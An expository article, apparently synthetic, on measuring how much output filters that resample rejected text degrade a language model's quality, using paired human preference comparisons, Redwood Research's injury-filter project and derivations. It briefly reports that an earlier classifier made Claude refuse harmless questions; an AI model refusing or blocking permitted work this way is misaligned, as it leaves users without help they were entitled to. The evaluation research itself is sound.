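# Estimating the quality cost of output filters using paired human preference comparisons

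## Output filters and the question of what they cost

An output filter is a classifier that checks a language model's output before a user sees it and blocks text that looks harmful. Developers add filters because a model that behaves well on average can still occasionally produce harmful text, and a second program that only has to recognise such text can catch much of it. But filters also block harmless text, and what the user receives instead may be worse than what the model first wrote.

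Commercial systems now run behind filters of this kind. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* screen all traffic to its language model, Claude, using a probe of the model's internal activations that takes little compute, and send suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that the earlier version made Claude somewhat more likely to refuse harmless questions, which frustrated users. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the newer system, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic.

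A refusal rate measures how often a filter blocks an output, but not how much worse the outputs become. This distinction matters most for filters that replace a blocked output with another one. Such a filter might replace a third of all outputs and leave readers no worse off, or replace only one in fifty but remove the outputs that people valued. A direct way to measure the loss in quality is to show people two outputs for the same prompt, one from the model alone and one from the model with its filter, and ask which is better.

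### Drawing until the filter accepts

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and draws from them at random, so the same prompt x can give a different output on every run. The model without a filter is the *base model*. The *filter* consists of a classifier and a threshold. The classifier takes the prompt and an output and returns a score between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that the output contains the unwanted content. The filter accepts the output if the score is below the threshold and rejects it otherwise, so a lower threshold makes the filter stricter.

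After the filter rejects an output, the system could refuse to answer or hand the prompt to another model. The simplest alternative is *rejection sampling*, which means drawing outputs from the base model until the filter accepts one. The *filtered system* consists of the base model, the filter and the rule for what happens after a rejection.

In this invented example, a system continues stories and must not injure anyone in them. The prompt is "Mara backed along the castle wall. The guard drew his sword. He was three steps away." The threshold is 0.10. The base model first writes "He swung, and the blade opened her forearm." The classifier scores this sentence 0.97, and the filter rejects it. The base model starts again from the same prompt, with no record of the first attempt, and writes "She ducked, and the sword struck sparks from the stone." This scores 0.04 and goes to the reader. With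 a threshold of 0.002, the filter would have rejected this sentence too, and the base model would have kept trying, perhaps until it wrote "She asked him to wait", which scores 0.001. Nobody gets hurt in the sentence about the sparks, and many readers would prefer it to the one about waiting.

Write a(x) for the acceptance probability, the chance that one base-model output for prompt x passes the filter, and r(x) = 1 - a(x) for the rejection probability. The draws are independent, so the loop needs 1/a(x) draws on average. It is also easy to work out what comes out at the end. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the base model writes y, and suppose that y is an output that the filter accepts. The loop returns y at the first draw with probability p(y|x), at the second with probability r(x)p(y|x), at the third with probability r(x)²p(y|x), and so on. The sum is

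p(y|x) / (1 - r(x)) = p(y|x) / a(x).

The filter gives rejected outputs probability zero and multiplies the probability of every other output by 1/a(x), so the remaining outputs keep their relative odds. The filtered system can therefore write only what the base model could have written, and any loss of quality must come from removing the rejected outputs.

### The Redwood Research project

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, carried out the most complete published study of how much such a filter reduces output quality. The project began in August 2021 and ran into 2022, using models that are tiny by the standards of 2026. It is now of historical interest as safety engineering, but its statistical problems are still relevant.

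In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a system receives three sentences of fan fiction (stories that amateurs write about existing characters) and has to add one more without introducing a new injury or making an existing one worse. An injury counted if it was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut and had begun by the end of the added sentence. Illness and death also counted. The choice of injuries was arbitrary. They stood in for some catastrophic act that a future system must never commit, and people could recognise them without special training.

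The team built the base model by fine-tuning (further training) GPT-Neo-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, on stories from fanfiction.net. They built the filter by fine-tuning a 304-million-parameter version of DeBERTa, a model better suited to classification than to writing, on 166,210 examples labelled by paid contractors. They treated examples labelled "Unsure" as injuries to make the classifier cautious. The filtered system drew up to 100 outputs per prompt and returned nothing if the filter rejected them all. If each output has a 95% chance of rejection, this happens about 0.6% of the time (0.95^100 ≈ 0.006); at 99%, it happens more than a third of the time. In a test on 5,000 prompts, only 3 to 13 ended with no output, depending on which of four classifiers the team used.

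On ordinary prompts, filtering with the first of these classifiers cut the share of outputs with a new injury from about 2.4% to about 0.003%, though the lower figure is based on only two missed injuries. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, first author Daniel Ziegler (posting as dmz, 2022) later wrote that the team had fallen well short of its aim of a system that never produced an injury, and that the tone of their original blog post had been "too positive".

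### What a stricter threshold buys and what it may cost

The injuries the classifier misses tend to be those that a text only implies. *Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021), an early account of the project, gives the example of a narrator who fires a gun at a man, followed by the sentence "It had the effect that you'd expect." The filter of the time let this through. Lowering the threshold catches more such cases because the filter then rejects even outputs with low injury scores. The project's public demonstration in September 2021 rejected anything with a score above 10%, although Shlegeris warned that the scores were badly calibrated and that the true chance of injury at that score was much lower. The final thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%.

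At the final thresholds, the classifiers also rejected roughly a quarter of the outputs that contained no injury. For single random outputs, harmful and harmless together, Ziegler and colleagues give a rejection rate of about 30% in one version of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* and about 25% in the NeurIPS proceedings version. Both versions report that the filter rejected 50–60% of the outputs that the base model proposed during rejection sampling.

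The two kinds of figure can differ without contradicting each other. Take four prompts with acceptance probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. If each prompt gets one draw, 30% of the draws fail on average. If the loop instead redraws until every prompt has an accepted output, it needs on average about 1.1, 1.1, 1.25 and 5 draws, or 8.5 in total, and 53% of them fail. Most of these failures come from the difficult prompt because it needs the most redraws. A rejection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts one draw per prompt or every draw in the loop.

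Evaluating a filter requires some measure of quality, because otherwise a classifier that calls everything unsafe would win, as Ziegler explained in an interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. Ziegler thought a comparison of output quality was better motivated than the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless outputs that the filter rejects. The same false positive rate can go with no loss of quality, if the next draw is as good as the one wrongly rejected, or with a real loss, if the filter mainly rejects lively sentences and the replacements are dull. In both cases the extra draws take computing time. Ziegler described the quality measure as an attempt to measure the "alignment tax", the performance that a system gives up in exchange for being safe.

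People must judge the quality of a story continuation because nobody can write down a formula for it. In the Redwood project, contractors received brief instructions and 30 examples. They looked for reasonable, grammatical and coherent continuations that made sense as part of the story. Ziegler conceded to Filan that this was quite subjective, but argued that the exact standard mattered less than applying it consistently. The team asked contractors to compare two outputs rather than score each one out of ten, because earlier research had found that different raters' absolute scores are hard to put on a common scale.

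Stories are probably an easy case. Filan pointed out that many continuations of a story are about equally good, whereas a Go player has to choose from a narrow range of moves to win. Ziegler agreed, and guessed that on tasks like Go such a strict threshold would significantly reduce quality. The raters also saw only one added sentence at a time, and Ziegler expected that over a whole story, a system that has to keep avoiding injuries would "get kind of boring at some point". The team had also mistakenly trained the base model on the first files of the archive in alphabetical order, most of them about the teenage spy Alex Rider, and Ziegler allowed that a weaker base model may have set a standard that was easier to match. The quality loss that Redwood measured is therefore a poor guide to the loss from filtering, say, mathematical proofs, although the method of measuring it does not depend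 on the task.

### The paired procedure and two problems

The procedure that Shlegeris set out in 2021 has five steps:

1. Choose a random prompt from the distribution of prompts that one cares about.
2. Draw one output from the base model. This is the unfiltered output.
3. Draw outputs from the base model until the filter accepts one. This is the filtered output.
4. Show a person the prompt and the two outputs, and ask which is better.
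5. Do this many times, and take the proportion of comparisons that the filtered output wins.

Step 3 begins with a fresh draw, even if the output from step 2 would have passed the filter. The person therefore normally sees two different texts, which are independent given the prompt. The proportion in step 5 estimates the preference rate Q, where 50% means no difference between the filtered system and the base model. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure. Redwood aimed for a proportion of about 50%.

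Most of the human effort in these comparisons is wasted. The filtered output always passes the filter, and the unfiltered output often does too. Shlegeris observed that when both pass, the two processes could just as easily have returned each other's outputs, so asking a person to choose between them is pointless. With a rejection rate of 30%, both outputs pass in about 700 of every 1,000 comparisons. A perfectly accurate filter, which rejected only the 2.4% of outputs with a real injury, would raise that number to 976.

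Discarding the pairs in which the filter blocked nothing and counting wins among the rest can bias the estimate. The proportion of wins among the remaining pairs measures the filter's effect only where it acts. If the filtered output loses more often than not in those pairs, that proportion exaggerates the loss over all prompts. Shlegeris therefore asked for an unbiased process that needs fewer human judgements.

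His second problem came from trying to solve the first. Because a filter has little effect on most prompts, one can oversample the prompts on which it is active, then correct for this by giving each of them less weight. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and it works only if the weights match how the prompts were drawn. Suppose that fight scenes make up 1% of the prompts that matter but half of those in the sample. Without the correction, they would have half the weight in the win rate instead of 1%.

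Redwood made a mistake of this sort when it sampled its prompts with the wrong weights. Starting again would have meant paying for new human judgements, which were a serious expense for the project. When the team found that it had also used the wrong estimator for its safety results, it already had two labels for each of about 100,000 examples, and it corrected the calculation instead of collecting new data. For the quality comparisons, Shlegeris wanted to know how to estimate the filtered system's quality from the existing judgements, and how large the error bars should be.

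## What the preference rate measures

To define the preference rate Q exactly, Ziegler and colleagues score each comparison 1 if the rater prefers the filtered system's output, 0 if the rater prefers the base model's, and ½ if the rater has no preference. Q is the average score over all prompts and all pairs of independently drawn outputs:

Q = P(rater prefers the filtered output) + ½ P(tie).

The quality cost is C = 50% - Q, in percentage points.

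Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons the filtered system wins 100, loses 140 and ties 760. Then Q is (100 + 380)/1,000 = 48%, and C is 2 points. C is half the difference between the share of losses and the share of wins, so a C of 2 points means that the filtered system loses four more comparisons in every hundred than it wins. Leaving out the ties would give a win rate of 100/240, or about 42%, and C would be about 8 points instead of 2. Counting each tie as half a win also ensures that the base model scores exactly 50% against itself. C can be negative if the filter mostly removes outputs that readers disliked.

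On 5,000 prompts, Redwood's four filtered systems had preference rates between 49.2% and 49.6%, a quality cost of 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 points either way. The team had picked the thresholds to produce roughly this result. Using an earlier set of comparisons, it had looked for the lowest threshold that kept the lower end of the preference rate's confidence interval above 48%. The test on 5,000 prompts only checked that choice.

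While training its classifiers, the team had used a measure that requires no raters, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Under rejection sampling, the divergence of the filtered system from the base model at prompt x is ln(1/a(x)), because the filter multiplies the probability of every accepted output by 1/a(x). The team set its thresholds at a divergence of 0.5, which for a single prompt means accepting about 61% of the outputs. However, the divergence is the same whether the filter removes the best 39% of the outputs or the worst 39%.

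### Comparisons instead of marks

Redwood avoided marks out of ten because raters use such scales differently. One rater might give most sentences a 7 or 8 while another gives the same sentences a 3 or 4. If the generous rater happens to see more of the filtered outputs, the filter will appear to improve the stories.

When the same rater marks both outputs of a pair, the rater's generosity cancels out in the difference between the two marks. But a rater who uses the whole scale from 1 to 10 still has several times the influence of one who stays between 6 and 8. In a comparison, each rater only picks the better output, so every rater has the same influence. Some earlier researchers fitted a numerical quality function to such comparisons, whereas Ziegler and colleagues reported the fraction of wins.

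### Filters that beat one another in a circle

Preference rates do not always put systems in a consistent order. A standard illustration uses three dice, each with three equally likely numbers. Die A has 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7. Throwing two of the dice together gives nine equally likely results, and the higher number wins. A beats B in five of the nine, because 2 and 4 each beat 1, and 9 beats all three of B's numbers. B beats C in five of the nine, because 6 beats 3 and 5, and 8 beats all three of C's numbers. C beats A in five of the nine, because 3 beats 2, and 5 and 7 each beat 2 and 4.

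The same thing can happen with text generators. Suppose a base model continues a prompt with one of nine sentences, all equally likely, and all readers agree on their order from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). Three filters each accept three of these sentences, grouped as on the dice. With filter A, the system usually writes poor sentences but sometimes writes the best one. With filter B, it usually writes good sentences but sometimes writes the worst one, and with filter C it stays in the middle. Readers prefer A's outputs to B's 56% of the time, B's to C's 56% of the time, and C's to A's 56% of the time. Since all readers rank the sentences the same way, this cycle arises only because each system draws its sentences at random.

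The Redwood team knew this in 2021 and called the property badly behaved. It expected no harm in its own case because it would always compare against the same unfiltered base model. This does avoid the circle, since each filter then gets a single number and the numbers can be ranked. In the example, a sentence of quality k beats k - 1 of the nine base-model sentences and ties with one, so its score is (k - ½)/9. The average quality in each of the three groups is 5, so all three filters have a preference rate of exactly 50% and a quality cost of zero.

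Comparing each filter with the base model doesn't show which of two filters is better. Filters A and B both have a quality cost of zero, yet readers who saw their outputs side by side would choose A's more often. A direct comparison can even reverse the ranking. If filter A accepted sentences 2, 3 and 9 instead of 2, 4 and 9, its preference rate against the base model would fall to 46.3%, a quality cost of 3.7 points, but it would still beat B in five of nine comparisons. A developer who wants to replace one filter with another should therefore compare the two filtered systems directly. With three or more candidates, direct comparisons may produce no overall winner.

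Many researchers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each output has a hidden score and the chance that a reader prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that, under this assumption, a generator with the highest possible win rate against one opponent also has the highest possible win rate against every other opponent. But this result identifies only the best possible generator, which would always write a top-scoring sentence, and does not rank the others. If the nine sentences have widely spaced hidden scores, readers almost always choose the one with the higher score, and the three filters still beat one another in a circle.

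A ranking can also depend on how the outputs are paired. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) compares the usual practice, in which each model draws its output independently, with having all models use the same random numbers. In its worked example, two prompts each have one better and one worse answer. Three models give the better answer to the first prompt with probabilities 0.40, 0.48 and 0.50, and to the second with probabilities 1, 0.90 and 0.89. The third model has the highest average win rate with independent draws, but the first model does with shared random numbers.

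However, Corvelo Benz and colleagues give no credit for a tie, and sharing random numbers turns many wins and losses into ties. If ties count as half a win, the three models score 50.4%, 49.6% and 50.0% under both methods, and the reversal disappears. Counting ties this way removes the effect of sharing because the answers come in only two grades. With more grades, how the draws are paired can change the result. If filters A and B in the nine-sentence example always drew their worst sentences together, their middle ones together and their best ones together, A would win two of three comparisons instead of five of nine. The definition of Q therefore requires the two draws to be independent.

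### Small and large losses count the same

A comparison records which output is better but not by how much. Suppose a filter changes 100 of 1,000 outputs. In 60 cases the replacement reads slightly better, a gain of 1 unit each for the reader. In the other 40, a useless answer replaces a sound one, a loss of 50 units each. The 900 unchanged outputs are ties. Q is (60 + 450)/1,000 = 51%, so the filter seems to improve the system, although readers have gained 60 units and lost 2,000. For the same reason, Redwood's quality loss of 0.4 to 0.8 points could be trivial or serious.

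A preference rate also doesn't capture the size of a filter's benefits. Ziegler and colleagues note that one could in principle include harmful outputs in the quality measure by giving them a very negative score. A preference rate can't do this, because preventing a catastrophe counts as at most one won comparison. A developer therefore has to measure safety separately, as Redwood did.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that comparisons are the wrong kind of data for choosing between models. In their example, one model is better by 100 units on one prompt, where it corrects a dangerous medical error, and a second model is better by 0.2 units on each of two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far better overall. They also prove that no procedure that uses only comparisons, however many, can always find the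 preferred model. Their proof uses two models and two prompts, with each model better on one prompt. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data are identical, so the procedure must choose the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

Zhang and Ranganath, by contrast, argue that win rate is the only evaluation that can matter when only preference data is available. They require that, when there is one prompt and each model has one output, a measure must rise with the probability that people prefer the evaluated model's output. They also require the measure to weight every prompt and output in proportion to how often it occurs. Accuracy at ranking a stored set of outputs fails the second requirement because the model may rarely write those outputs itself. The only measures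 that meet both requirements are averages of h(p), where p is the probability that people prefer the model's output to its opponent's and h is any strictly increasing function. Setting h(p) = p gives Q.

The two results are compatible. Zhang and Ranganath show how to use comparisons when no other data is available, and Whitfill and Slocum show that comparisons alone may not be enough. Choosing a different h helps little. It can give more weight to cases where nearly everyone agrees, but agreement is a poor guide to importance. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, nearly everyone prefers text without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous advice.

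Their own proposal is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five annotators and divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale. In one experiment, they used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could also say which model they preferred overall. A training method that used only comparisons favoured the preferred model in 83% of 401 cases, and one that used the amounts did so in 90%. Comparisons alone were thus usually enough to identify the preferred model, at least with so few prompts.

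A second experiment is more relevant to the problem with Q. Two trained models produced the preferred response 51.1% and 51.6% of the time. Weighting each case by the amount people said they would pay widened the gap to about four percentage points. Asking annotators how much they would pay could also show whether a filter's losses are serious, although the payments in this experiment were hypothetical. Annotators reported that the question slowed each judgement by only about 6–10%.

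### The choice of prompts

Q is also an average over prompts, and Zhang and Ranganath leave the choice of prompts to the user. Testing the injury filter on random excerpts of fan fiction, the obvious choice, mostly measures quality on prompts where avoiding injuries is easy. In 2021 the Redwood team found that fewer than 1% of these excerpts were at all likely to lead to an injury in the next sentence.

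Suppose a filter doesn't reduce quality on 99% of prompts, but the filtered system loses every comparison on the remaining 1%. The overall preference rate then falls by 0.5 points, less than the 0.7-point uncertainty in Redwood's results. A large loss of quality on such prompts is quite plausible. If a prompt ends with a sword already coming down, an injury may be the natural next sentence, and every harmless continuation may seem contrived.

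Redwood's final thresholds were so strict, though, that the filters also rejected many harmless outputs on ordinary prompts. Random excerpts test how these rejections affect quality, but telling false alarms from correct blocks requires further labels. The base model's injury rate of 2.4% also suggests that some injuries came from prompts that looked harmless, since even if 1% of prompts always led to injury, they would account for only 1% of outputs. This comparison is rough because the team sampled its excerpts less uniformly early in the project.

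The team also considered using only excerpts that the original author had continued with an injury, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose Q is 35% on fight scenes and 49.8% on everything else. The quality cost is then 0.35 points if fight scenes make up 1% of the prompts and 7.6 points if they make up half. The smaller figure describes the loss to readers of fan fiction in general, and the larger one the loss to readers who mostly want fight scenes. Since Q for a mixture of prompts is the weighted average of its values for each kind of prompt, a developer can report those values and let others apply their own weights.

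### Tasks with many good answers and tasks with few

A filter can only reduce quality if some of the base model's outputs are better than others. To make this precise, let q(x,y) be the probability that a reader prefers output y to a fresh base-model output for the same prompt, with a tie counted as half. Let f(x,y) be 1 if the filter accepts y and 0 if it rejects y. Zhang and Ranganath derive a formula for the win rate of a model trained on filtered outputs against the model that wrote them. Ideal training of this kind gives the same distribution of outputs as rejection sampling, so the formula also applies to the filtered system:

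Q = 50% + the average over prompts of Cov(f, q) / a(x).

The covariance, taken over base-model outputs for prompt x, is positive if the filter tends to accept the better outputs and negative if it tends to reject them. If acceptance is unrelated to quality, Q stays at 50% however many outputs the filter rejects. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of f is √(a(x)r(x)), so the quality cost at a prompt is at most √(r(x)/a(x)) times the standard deviation of q. With a rejection probability of 30%, this limit is about two thirds of the standard deviation of q. The limit is close to zero if readers like all the outputs about equally.

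Stories are probably an easy case. Ziegler and colleagues thought that a filter could often reject half of the outputs in open-ended writing without a serious loss of quality, provided that avoiding the harm did not strongly conflict with quality. Ziegler and Filan suggested tasks with a narrower target, such as playing Go, proving a theorem, writing a sonnet or telling a story with a prescribed outcome.

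Suppose a base model writes a correct proof half the time, and readers prefer any correct proof to any wrong one but are otherwise indifferent. A filter wrongly rejects half of the correct proofs and none of the wrong ones, so it rejects 25% of all outputs. Correct proofs make up half of the base model's outputs but only a third of those the filter accepts. The quality cost is half of this difference, or 8.3 percentage points. A filter that rejected 25% of a set of equally good story continuations would have no quality cost.

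The example also shows why quality is easier to keep when the base model is weak, which Ziegler suspected was the case with Redwood's. If the base model proves the theorem only 2% of the time, the same filter lowers this to about 1%, and the quality cost is 0.5 points. A test on a weak model can therefore greatly understate the quality cost of the same filter on a better one. But the quality cost does not keep rising with ability. It is 4.1 points for a model that is right 90% of the time, because the next draw after a wrong rejection is usually correct too.

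## Why pairs in which both outputs pass need no judgement

Every comparison in the paired procedure is either a *both-pass pair*, in which the filter accepts both outputs, or a *split pair*, in which it accepts the filtered system's output and rejects the base model's. Nobody needs to judge a both-pass pair because, as Shlegeris remarks in *Redwood Research’s current project*, the two processes could have returned each other's outputs. Turning this remark into a proof also gives a formula for the quality cost and shows for which filters the remark is false.

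### Both-pass pairs average one half

Given that the base model's output for a prompt x passes the filter, each passing output y has probability p(y|x)/a(x). Under rejection sampling, the filtered system's output has the same distribution. The two outputs are also independent, because the filtered system starts with a fresh draw. Swapping the outputs in a both-pass pair therefore gives an equally likely pair.

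Write s(z,y) for the average score when the filtered system writes z and the base model writes y. One output's win is the other's loss, and a tie gives half a point to each, so s(z,y) + s(y,z) = 1. Let Z and Y be the two outputs of a both-pass pair. Since swapping them does not change the probabilities,

E[s(Z,Y)] = E[s(Y,Z)] = 1 - E[s(Z,Y)],

and the expected score is exactly ½.

Two outputs that both pass can still differ in quality. In the example of Mara and the guard, a threshold of 0.10 lets through both the sentence about the sparks and "She asked him to wait", and every reader may prefer the sparks. When both outputs pass, the base model is as likely to have written that sentence as the filtered system is, so over many such pairs each system wins half of the time.

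The proof requires only that the score depends on the two texts and not on which system wrote them. Readers' preferences may be circular or differ from one reader to the next. If readers tend to favour whichever text they see first, showing the two in random order restores the required condition.

### The quality cost depends only on split pairs

For a split pair at prompt x, let w(x) be the chance that a reader prefers the accepted output to the rejected one, with a tie counted as half. The base model's output passes with probability a(x), which gives an average score of ½, and fails with probability r(x), which gives w(x). The preference rate at this prompt is

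a(x)/2 + r(x)w(x) = ½ + r(x)(w(x) - ½).

Averaging over the prompts gives

Q = ½ + E[r(x)(w(x) - ½)].

If w is the average of w(x) over prompts, weighted in proportion to r(x), then

C = R(½ - w).

The quality cost is the rejection rate multiplied by how far the split-pair preference rate, w, falls below one half. Very different filters can have the same quality cost. It is 0.6 percentage points for a filter that rejects 30% of outputs and has a w of 48%, and also for one that rejects 1.5% and has a w of 10%. The first filter replaces many sentences with others that are nearly as good, while the second replaces a few that readers clearly preferred.

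We can check the formula above against the earlier proofs example, which has a rejection rate of 25%. Every rejected proof is correct, and so are one third of the accepted ones. In a split pair, the accepted proof therefore ties one time in three and otherwise loses, so w is 1/6. The quality cost is 25% × (½ - 1/6), or 8.3 points, as before. In general, the covariance between acceptance and quality at a prompt equals a(x)r(x)(w(x) - ½), so Zhang and Ranganath's formula agrees with the one above.

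A developer draws the two outputs for each prompt and runs the filter on the base model's output. If that output passes, the comparison scores ½ without anyone reading it; otherwise, a rater judges the pair. Suppose 700 of 1,000 comparisons are both-pass pairs, and the filtered system wins 120, loses 132 and ties 48 of the other 300. Those 300 contribute 144 points and the both-pass pairs 350, so Q is 49.4% and the quality cost is 0.6 percentage points. Leaving out the 700 unread comparisons would give 144/300, or 48%, and make the cost look like 2 percentage points. Using the known average of ½ for both-pass pairs instead of raters' scores also removes some of the random error in the estimate.

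Ziegler and colleagues used this rule in their final test, marking pairs in which both outputs passed as equal in quality and asking contractors to judge only the rest. When 100 attempts produced no accepted output, they counted the comparison as a loss. Scoring these comparisons as losses instead of ties lowers Q by only 0.13 points, even for the filter with the most such prompts. The limit of 100 attempts does not affect the proof for the other comparisons, because an accepted output has the same distribution whichever attempt produces it.

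Their results also give a rough value for w. Dividing the measured quality loss of 0.4 to 0.8 points by the rejection rate of 25–30% puts w about 1 to 3 points below one half. Readers were therefore nearly indifferent between accepted and rejected sentences, which explains how the filters could reject so many with little loss of quality.

The weights in w matter when a filter acts mainly on a few prompts. The four prompts in the earlier example have rejection probabilities of 10%, 10%, 20% and 80%. If w(x) is 50% on the first three and 30% on the fourth, only the fourth contributes to the cost, which is ¼ × 80% × 20%, or 4 points. Weighted by rejection probability, w is 36.7%, and 30% × (50% - 36.7%) gives the same 4 points. The unweighted average of w(x) is 45%, which would give a cost of only 1.5 points.

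Drawing prompts at random, with one base-model output for each, produces the correct weights. Using every output that the filter rejects during rejection sampling would require no extra sampling, but it would give the fourth prompt too much weight. That prompt produces four rejected outputs on average, while the other three together produce about half of one. Pairing all of them with accepted outputs would lower w to about 32% and raise the apparent quality cost to 5.4 points.

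### Reusing the base model's first draw

Ordinary use of a filter also shows why both-pass pairs need no judgement. The base model writes an output, and if it passes, the user receives it, so the filtered system produces no separate output to compare. A test can work the same way, with the filtered system returning the base model's output whenever it passes and drawing again only when it fails.

The filtered system's outputs have the same distribution as before. It can return an accepted output y in two ways. Either the base model writes y at once, with probability p(y|x), or the first output fails and a later draw gives y, with probability r(x) × p(y|x)/a(x). Adding the two gives

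p(y|x) × (a(x) + r(x))/a(x) = p(y|x)/a(x).

The preference rate is also unchanged. With probability a(x), the two outputs are the same text and the comparison is a tie, which scores ½. With probability r(x), the base model's output fails and the filtered system returns an independent accepted output. These pairs are the split pairs of the original procedure, with the same average score w(x). The preference rate is therefore a(x)/2 + r(x)w(x).

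Reusing the draw also makes the result easier to interpret, because each comparison is between what a user receives with the filter and what the same user would have received without it. If the filter does nothing, the two outputs are identical, so no one needs to judge them.

In statistics, a *coupling* is a way of producing two random results together so that each keeps its own distribution. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, use one to compare a language model with updated versions of itself. Their method draws an output from the original model, then reuses it for the updated model with probability equal to the updated model's probability for that output divided by the original's, or always if this ratio is above 1. If the method does not reuse the output, it draws a new one from those to which the updated model gives more probability than the original does, in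 proportion to the excess.

For a filter, this procedure is the same as reusing the first draw. If the output is accepted, the ratio is 1/a(x), which is at least 1, so the filtered system always copies it. If the output is rejected, the ratio is zero, so the system never copies it and draws a replacement instead. The excess probability of an accepted output is p(y|x)(1/a(x) - 1), which is proportional to p(y|x), so the replacement is an ordinary accepted draw.

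No other coupling makes the two outputs match more often. Wen (2026), in *Fast A/B/n Testing*, uses the general fact that the highest possible chance of a match is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For the filtered system and the base model, it is (r(x) + a(x)(1/a(x) - 1))/2 = r(x), so the rejection rate R is also the average distance between the two systems.

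Zhang and colleagues use scores for single outputs. When two models write the same response, its score cancels from the difference between them, so nobody needs to obtain it. They tested this on two small language models after brief further training, with other language models as judges. With the copying procedure, they avoided 56% and 90% of the scores that remained after they removed repeated requests for the same score. They avoided almost none when the models wrote independently, because two models seldom write exactly the same full response.

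A filter with rejection sampling doesn't have this difficulty. Its both-pass pairs need no judgement even when the two texts are completely different, because the proof relies on the texts having the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues give a similar small example. In one draw the original model writes A and the updated model writes B, and in another draw the reverse happens. The two differences in score cancel, whatever the scores of A and B. With filters, the differences cancel on average, and each pair need not appear in both orders.

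### Why shared randomness is safe here

Couplings can change the outcome of preference comparisons, so the proof for reused draws must show more than that each system's own outputs stay the same. Corvelo Benz and colleagues studied a different coupling, shared random numbers, which in effect runs all models with the same random seed. Similar models then tend to write similar responses.

On tests with right and wrong answers, sharing the random numbers between two models leaves the average difference between them unchanged, and makes it less noisy whenever the models tend to be right and wrong together. In experiments, sharing them cut the number of samples needed to reach the same accuracy by up to 75%. The savings were largest for very similar models.

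Sharing random numbers changed the preference ranking in a real comparison as well as in their example with two prompts. They ran six versions of Llama, Meta's family of open language models, on 500 questions from a public chatbot platform, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. When each model drew its own random numbers, the version with 8 billion parameters and a compressed copy shared first place, with average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared random numbers, the rates fell to 36.7% and 35.6%, and only the original ranked first. Ties between the two rose by 24%. Ties added nothing to the win rates, so some of this change probably comes from the scoring.

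For two models and only two possible answers, the quality cost would be the same under both methods. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that if one model gives the better answer with probability p and the other with probability q, wins minus losses equal p - q under either method.

But this does not extend to all comparisons of two systems. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample with three responses, where readers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Two identical systems each write all three equally often, so which one seems better depends only on how their outputs are paired. If the first system's A is always paired with the second's B, its B with C, and its C with A, the first system wins every time. If every pair is reversed, it loses every time. With independent draws, it would score 50%.

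Reusing the first draw avoids this because it changes only the pairs in which both outputs pass. It pairs each accepted output with itself, for a score of ½, which is also the average score for independent draws. In split pairs, the replacement is independent of the rejected output under both procedures.

This works only if the replacement is independent of the rejected output. Suppose the base model writes four sentences equally often, and readers rank them from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The filter rejects sentences 1 and 3. With independent replacements, sentence 4 beats both rejected sentences and sentence 2 beats one of them, so w is 75%. If reusing random seeds made sentence 2 always replace sentence 1 and sentence 4 always replace sentence 3, w would be 100%. If sentence 4 always replaced sentence 1 and sentence 2 always replaced sentence 3, w would be 50%. These values differ even though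 the filtered system writes sentences 2 and 4 equally often in all three cases. A developer should therefore use fresh random numbers after each rejection.

### Limits on the cost before anyone reads a pair

The formula C = R(½ - w) puts bounds on the quality cost before any rater has started work. Since w is between 0 and 100%, the quality cost is at most R/2, and the filter can improve the preference rate by at most R/2. Estimating R takes only the computing time to draw outputs from the base model and run the filter on them.

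This limit can be enough to show that a filter that rarely acts has an acceptable quality cost. A non-inferiority margin is the largest acceptable quality cost, set before the test. With a margin of 2 points, a filter that uses rejection sampling and rejects less than 4% of outputs meets the requirement without any human judgements. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05%. If a rejection-sampling filter rejected outputs at that rate, its quality cost would be at most 0.025 points.

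For a filter that rejects 30% of outputs, the limit is 15 points, which is far too loose to be useful. Redwood measured less than 1 point. But the limit cannot be lowered without human judgements, because a filter that always rejected the sentences readers liked best would reach it.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence that the Redwood team used during training gives a weaker limit still. Because of the shape of the logarithm, its average over prompts, E[-ln a(x)], is never smaller than -ln of the average acceptance probability:

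E[-ln a(x)] ≥ -ln(1 - R), so R ≤ 1 - e^(-divergence).

The team's working value of 0.5 therefore means a rejection rate of at most 39% and a quality cost of at most about 20 points, ten times the loss the team was willing to risk. The divergence alone would not have justified this value. Ziegler and colleagues explain that they chose it because an early evaluation by human raters had found no significant loss of quality at that level.

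Two sets of prompts can have the same average divergence but different rejection rates. The four prompts with acceptance probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 have an average divergence of 0.51 and a rejection rate of 30%. If all four had equal acceptance probabilities and the average divergence were still 0.51, the rejection rate would be 40%. The prompt with an acceptance probability of 0.2 accounts for almost four fifths of the total divergence. A prompt on which the filter accepted nothing would make the average infinite, even if it were one prompt in 5,000 and hardly affected R. The rejection rate is therefore simpler and more informative than the divergence for limiting the quality cost.

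### Filters for which both-pass pairs matter

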